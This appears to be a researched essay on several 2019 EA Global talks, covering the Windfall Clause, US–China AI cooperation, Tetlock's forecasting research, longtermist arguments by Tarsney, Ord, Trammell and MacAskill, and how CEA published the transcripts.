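O'Keefe had pitched the idea informally at a few places and received generally positive reactions. No leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause since. The 2020 report describes its authors as "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt the Clause, all things considered. By the time it came out, O'Keefe had joined OpenAI, which was among the project's funders.

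OpenAI was also O'Keefe's closest example of an AI firm making a similar promise. In 2019 it had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any profits beyond the caps were to go to the nonprofit that governed it. OpenAI abandoned the caps in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

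The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because profits would never have reached the caps. But if OpenAI earns the kind of profits O'Keefe had in mind, the nonprofit will probably receive much less than it would have under the caps. The warrant resembles a version of the Clause in the 2020 report, in which a firm must issue shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a certain level.

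### Two talks on China

O'Keefe hoped that a promise to share the gains worldwide would also give countries less reason to race each other. This effect depends heavily on China. O'Keefe and colleagues found that Chinese company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", though courts do not enforce this requirement. They stressed that none of them was an expert in Chinese law.

Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, specialised in China. His ChinAI newsletter offered weekly English translations of Chinese writing on AI, and his London talk drew on more than 70 issues of it. The talk has no transcript, and EA Global's description of the video, *Re-deciphering China's AI dream* (2019), includes little of his argument except that China is indispensable to AI governance.

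In an 80,000 Hours interview from the same period, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, Ding discussed an index he had built to compare countries' potential in AI. It combines data, hardware, research and talent, and the commercial AI industry, and it put China's capabilities at about half of America's. Ding also thought Western observers had misread China's 2017 national AI plan as a sign that their own countries needed to catch up, while Chinese strategists believed China was behind because the Obama administration had issued three white papers on AI in 2016.

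Brian Tse, a policy affiliate at the institute, gave a similar assessment in the Q&A after his own 2019 talk. He said China was "nowhere near" the United States in overall AI capabilities. He thought Chinese companies cared more about products and near-term profit, and typically employed two research engineers for every research scientist, while labs such as Google Brain had the reverse ratio. Both men's estimates are now out of date, because by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the leading American ones.

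Most of Tse's talk was about how the two countries could cooperate despite being rivals. He began with accidents, where their interests overlap most. He gave the example of the Chinese technology company Baidu, which had joined the Partnership on AI, a mostly Western consortium, partly because of its interest in safety. Tse wanted more cooperation of this kind, including joint technical standards and shared tests of how safely AI systems behave. Baidu left the Partnership in 2020.

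On misuse, Tse pointed to FIRST, an international body that helps organisations share information about cyberattacks. It began after an early computer worm and had both American and Chinese members. He thought AI labs could similarly agree on when to publish their research. OpenAI had withheld the full version of GPT-2 that year for fear of misuse, but withholding a model achieves little if a lab elsewhere releases an equivalent one.

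Tse also warned that AI labs racing each other might neglect safety to stay ahead. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, it emerged that engineers had turned off the emergency braking. Tse said they feared its oversensitivity would make them look bad next to competitors. Rival countries might make the same tradeoff with much more powerful systems. China promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and Tse asked whether countries could make similar promises about AI. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to verify that a country had not used a particular AI technology.

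His most ambitious suggestion was for other leading labs to copy a commitment in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence. As with the Windfall Clause, firms would agree to give up a prize before they know who will win it. But the charter is a public statement and not a contract, and OpenAI would presumably have to judge for itself whether a rival's values and safety were good enough, which would be especially difficult between an American and a Chinese lab.

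Tse took some hope from the reaction to the first gene-edited babies, born in China in 2018. Hundreds of Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, like their American and British colleagues, and the Chinese government began working on stricter rules. That was an easier case than AI, however. The scientist had worked in a small lab and had not fully complied with the regulations, so the government lost little by restricting him. AI, as Tse said, matters to the whole economy as well as to national security.

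## Forecasting and longtermist sessions, and how the talks were published

O'Keefe and Tse wanted firms and governments to make promises years before anyone knows how AI will turn out. Other speakers asked how much people can know about the future, and whether they should act now or wait. In San Francisco, the psychologist Philip Tetlock discussed his research on forecasting, and the economist Philip Trammell compared giving money away now with investing it to give later. In London, the philosopher Christian Tarsney spoke about predicting the far future, Toby Ord spoke about threats to humanity's survival, and MacAskill answered questions about a book he was writing on longtermism. CEA published only a video of MacAskill's session.

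### How far ahead forecasters can see

Tetlock became interested in political forecasts in 1984. Neither American liberals nor conservatives expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union, but both could explain them afterwards. So Tetlock began recording experts' predictions in advance. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he told Nathan Labenz, who had once forecast for his team, that when experts gave an event an 85% chance, it happened roughly 65–70% of the time. Well-read amateurs did about as well as specialists.

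His later work aimed to improve forecasts. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament with questions such as whether Greece would leave the euro. Tetlock's team chose promising forecasters, trained them, put some of them in teams and combined their answers statistically. The best, whom he called superforecasters, tended to be good at abstract puzzles and willing to treat their beliefs as hypotheses. They could also tell a 55% chance from a 45% one, while the worst forecasters mostly answered yes, no or maybe.

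Tetlock illustrated the statistics with five advisers who each tell the director of the CIA that there is a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they all relied on the same report, 70% is the right answer. But if each had different evidence, their agreement should make the director more confident. If the evidence is completely independent and the director starts from even odds, the odds multiply to (7/3)⁵, about 69 to 1, or a probability of almost 99%. Tetlock's statisticians turned 70% into roughly 85%, about what two independent pieces of evidence would justify. This adjustment helped them win the tournament, though it occasionally went badly wrong.

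Tetlock said algorithms did poorly on questions like these, though he suspected this would eventually change. AI systems have since become much better at forecasting and done well in contests against people.

The longest forecasts in the IARPA tournament covered 18 to 24 months, and the longest in Tetlock's earlier work covered five to ten years, but longtermists need forecasts over much longer periods. To connect short forecasts with distant outcomes, Tetlock proposed "Bayesian question clustering". Experts list events that would make a distant scenario more likely, and give each a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event is if the scenario is going to happen than if it isn't.

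One of Tetlock's scenarios was widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025. The experts gave a ratio of 2.5 to a robot completing an army navigation course by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by the same year. Someone who initially thought the scenario was 10% likely would raise that to about 36% if both events happened, assuming that neither made the other more likely. With ratios of 1.5 and 1.2, the estimate would rise to only 17%. The result depends heavily on the experts' numbers, and Tetlock thought experts were better at asking questions than at answering them. He thought the exercise was useful, but didn't claim that the numbers were correct.

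### Tarsney on influencing the far future

In his London talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney (2019) cited Tetlock's findings as one reason for pessimism. If experts struggle to predict events five years ahead, it is hard to believe that anyone can predict them a million years ahead. Tarsney had found no studies of how accuracy declines when the same kind of forecast is made over longer periods, which would at least allow researchers to extrapolate. He also worried about ideas nobody has had yet. A person planning for the distant future in 1800 knew nothing of evolution or computing, and people today may be missing something just as important.

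He also suspected that the things most worth changing are the hardest to predict, because other people will probably try to change them too. He could confidently predict that the local supercluster will still contain more than a million galaxies in a million years, but only because nobody can do anything about it. Initials carved deep in a rock in an empty field might last a thousand years because nobody cares enough to remove them.

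Tarsney's main reason for optimism came from a mathematical model in which someone puts the world into a better state, for example by preventing human extinction, but each year there is a fixed chance that some outside event undoes the benefit. He found that reducing the risk of extinction had a higher expected value than a comparable effort to help people in the near future, as long as that chance was below about 2 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, the better state would last 5,000 years on average. Tarsney thought the true long-run chance was probably lower, especially if people settle other planets. But the model leaves out the unknown ideas that worried him.

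Some changes might also be nearly permanent. The usual example is an AI system so powerful that it can impose its goals on the world indefinitely. Anyone who could influence the arrival of such a system in 50 years' time would not need to predict the next million years in detail. Some actions, such as improving how governments make decisions, might help whatever happens.

In the discussion, Tarsney raised a problem with the idea of permanent change. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of securing a benefit for a trillion years. On average that is a million years of benefit, 200 times as much as the 5,000 years above, although the action will almost certainly achieve nothing. Tarsney said that a theory could depend almost entirely on such tiny chances, and he left it to philosophers, economists and decision theorists to say whether people should accept that. He still thought longtermism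 was "very probably correct".

### Ord's estimate of the danger

Ord's talk previewed his book *The Precipice*. He argued that the first atomic bomb began a uniquely dangerous period because it gave humanity the power to destroy itself. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a totalitarian regime that never ends.

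Ord used the fossil record to argue that natural risks, such as asteroids, amount to at most about 1 in 10,000 per century. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. The record of other species is better evidence, because only survivors can make this calculation about themselves. Ord judged existing risks from human activity to be about 30 times larger than natural ones, and emerging risks about 50 times larger again, which comes to 15%, or roughly one in six, over the coming century.

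Most of the total therefore comes from the part with the least data. When Labenz asked how he reached one in six, Ord said the figure mostly reflected his beliefs about engineered pandemics, AI and unknown dangers, and that he didn't expect every reader to reach the same number.

A high estimate makes the danger seem more urgent but can also weaken the case for longtermism. One in six per century is about 18 in 10,000 per year, nine times Tarsney's threshold. If the risk stayed that high forever, humanity would last only about six centuries on average, so surviving this century would not secure a very long future. The argument works only if the risk later falls substantially.

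Ord expected that it could. His plan begins with "existential security", a state in which the risk stays low. People could then take their time deciding what kind of future they want, which he called the long reflection, before trying to bring it about. A constant risk of one in a million per century would give humanity about a million centuries on average. If the risk instead started at one in a million and fell by 1% each century, the total chance of a catastrophe over all future time would be only about 1 in 10,000. Ord saw no major obstacle to this, but his talk gave little detail on how institutions could keep the risk falling for so long.

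The proceeds of the book were going to organisations working on the long-term future, but he gave to global health from his ordinary income. He thought effective altruism would be much worse if it specialised in one area.

### Giving now or later

If Ord is right about this century, money spent soon could do far more good than money spent later. In the San Francisco talk *Philanthropy Timing and the Hinge of History*, Trammell (2019) treated this as one of several considerations for a donor, along with investment returns and the chance that the donor's values will change. The "hinge of history" is a time with high-impact opportunities that will soon disappear.

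Whether a donor should give now or invest and give later depends on investment returns, the risk of losing the fund, and how quickly good opportunities become more expensive. Small changes in these rates can reverse the answer, and nobody knows what they will be over a century. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 growing at 5% a year to $125,000 in a century (more precisely, about $131,500). If there is a 2% chance each year that a government seizes the fund or that its managers stop caring about the donor's aims, the expected sum is only about $17,400. If good opportunities also become 3% more expensive each year, that sum buys less than $1,000 does today, and the donor should give now.

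In *Are we living at the hinge of history*, MacAskill argues against the claim that the present is the most influential time. There have been many other times and there may be many more, so the chance that this one is the most influential starts out very low. People have also become better informed over the centuries, and later generations may know better how to use money. He considers the reply that this is the most dangerous period because people have not yet settled other planets.

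Tetlock had given a reason for similar caution when he described work by the sociologist Duncan Watts, which compared the events people once thought historic with those that later generations cared about. People usually misjudged which events of their own time would matter, although they recognised the importance of the atomic bomb and the discovery of DNA. Ord's argument depends on new weapons and technologies, so it could be another exception.

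### From the stage to the page

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) filmed the talks, lightly edited the transcripts for clarity, and posted them on the EA Forum and effectivealtruism.org. Its Forum account, EA Global, has published 383 posts of talks and transcripts from EA Global and EAGx conferences. CEA said that it produced transcripts for most EA Global talks, but transcript coverage of the London sessions was poor. On the Forum pages for Ding, MacAskill and Tarsney, CEA says it may add or plans to add a transcript, and invites volunteers to make one. Tarsney's employer, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, published its own transcript.

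When a talk's text was published, it could take months to appear. An online bibliography dates the text of Trammell's talk, *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history* (2020), to 11 February 2020, almost eight months after he spoke. It dates Christiano's text, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), to 3 April, more than nine months after the conference. Tetlock's transcript was still being edited after 10 September 2019, because an editors' note says the conversation took place before John Bolton was fired as national security adviser on that date. 80,000 Hours also recorded a separate interview with Tetlock at the conference and, according to its *Effective Altruism* collection, broadcast it within a week, on 28 June.

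The date on a Forum page can also mislead by being too early. The page for Christian Tarsney's video, *Christian Tarsney* (EA Global, 2019), is dated 7:40 on 18 October, the morning of the conference's first day. CEA presumably backdated it.

The posts drew little discussion. Karma, in the table, is the Forum's score for readers' votes.

| Speaker | Transcript on the Forum | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
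| O'Keefe | yes | 15 | 2 |
| Tetlock | yes | 13 | 1 |
| Ding | no | 13 | 0 |
| Ord | yes | 11 | 2 |
| MacAskill | no | 9 | 0 |
| Stuhlmüller | yes | 7 | 1 |

The only comment on Tetlock's talk came from someone glad that CEA was transcribing the talks, and the only comment on Stuhlmüller's was his own. Written posts on the same subjects got a bigger response. O'Keefe's list of his posts, *AI Benefits* (Cullen, 2021), shows 55 karma and 21 comments for the Windfall Clause report. An essay that MacAskill posted between the two conferences, which became his hinge of history paper, got 205 karma and 147 comments. The talks may still have reached many people. By CEA's count, its content apart from the newsletter reached tens of thousands of people a month, though it gave no figures for individual talks.

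So few readers commented that mistakes could easily go unnoticed. When O'Keefe mentioned "s-risks", the editors explained the term in square brackets as systemic risks. A reader pointed out that it means suffering risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Words in square brackets are generally the editors', so quoting them as the speaker's risks misattribution.

Other errors are not marked with brackets. Tetlock's transcript reads "It's not that each of these micro-indicators has some diagnosticity", although his method assumes that each one does. Stuhlmüller wrote that he hadn't reviewed his transcript and probably stood by his annotated slides more than by what he had said on stage. In the bibliography's AI-generated abstract for Christiano, he wants systems that directly understand human values, but he actually preferred to build a better teacher. The Global Priorities Institute's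 transcript of Tarsney is easier to check because it keeps his hesitations, marks an inaudible passage and gives the video time every two minutes.

The introduction to Ord's transcript says that CEA filmed the talk in London, but an editors' note says only that the questions and answers come from his London delivery, so the main text may come from another occasion. Labenz's question about the probabilities also includes a passage in square brackets that repeats part of the talk almost word for word. Both the main text and the questions and answers are worth checking against the video before quoting them as something said in London.
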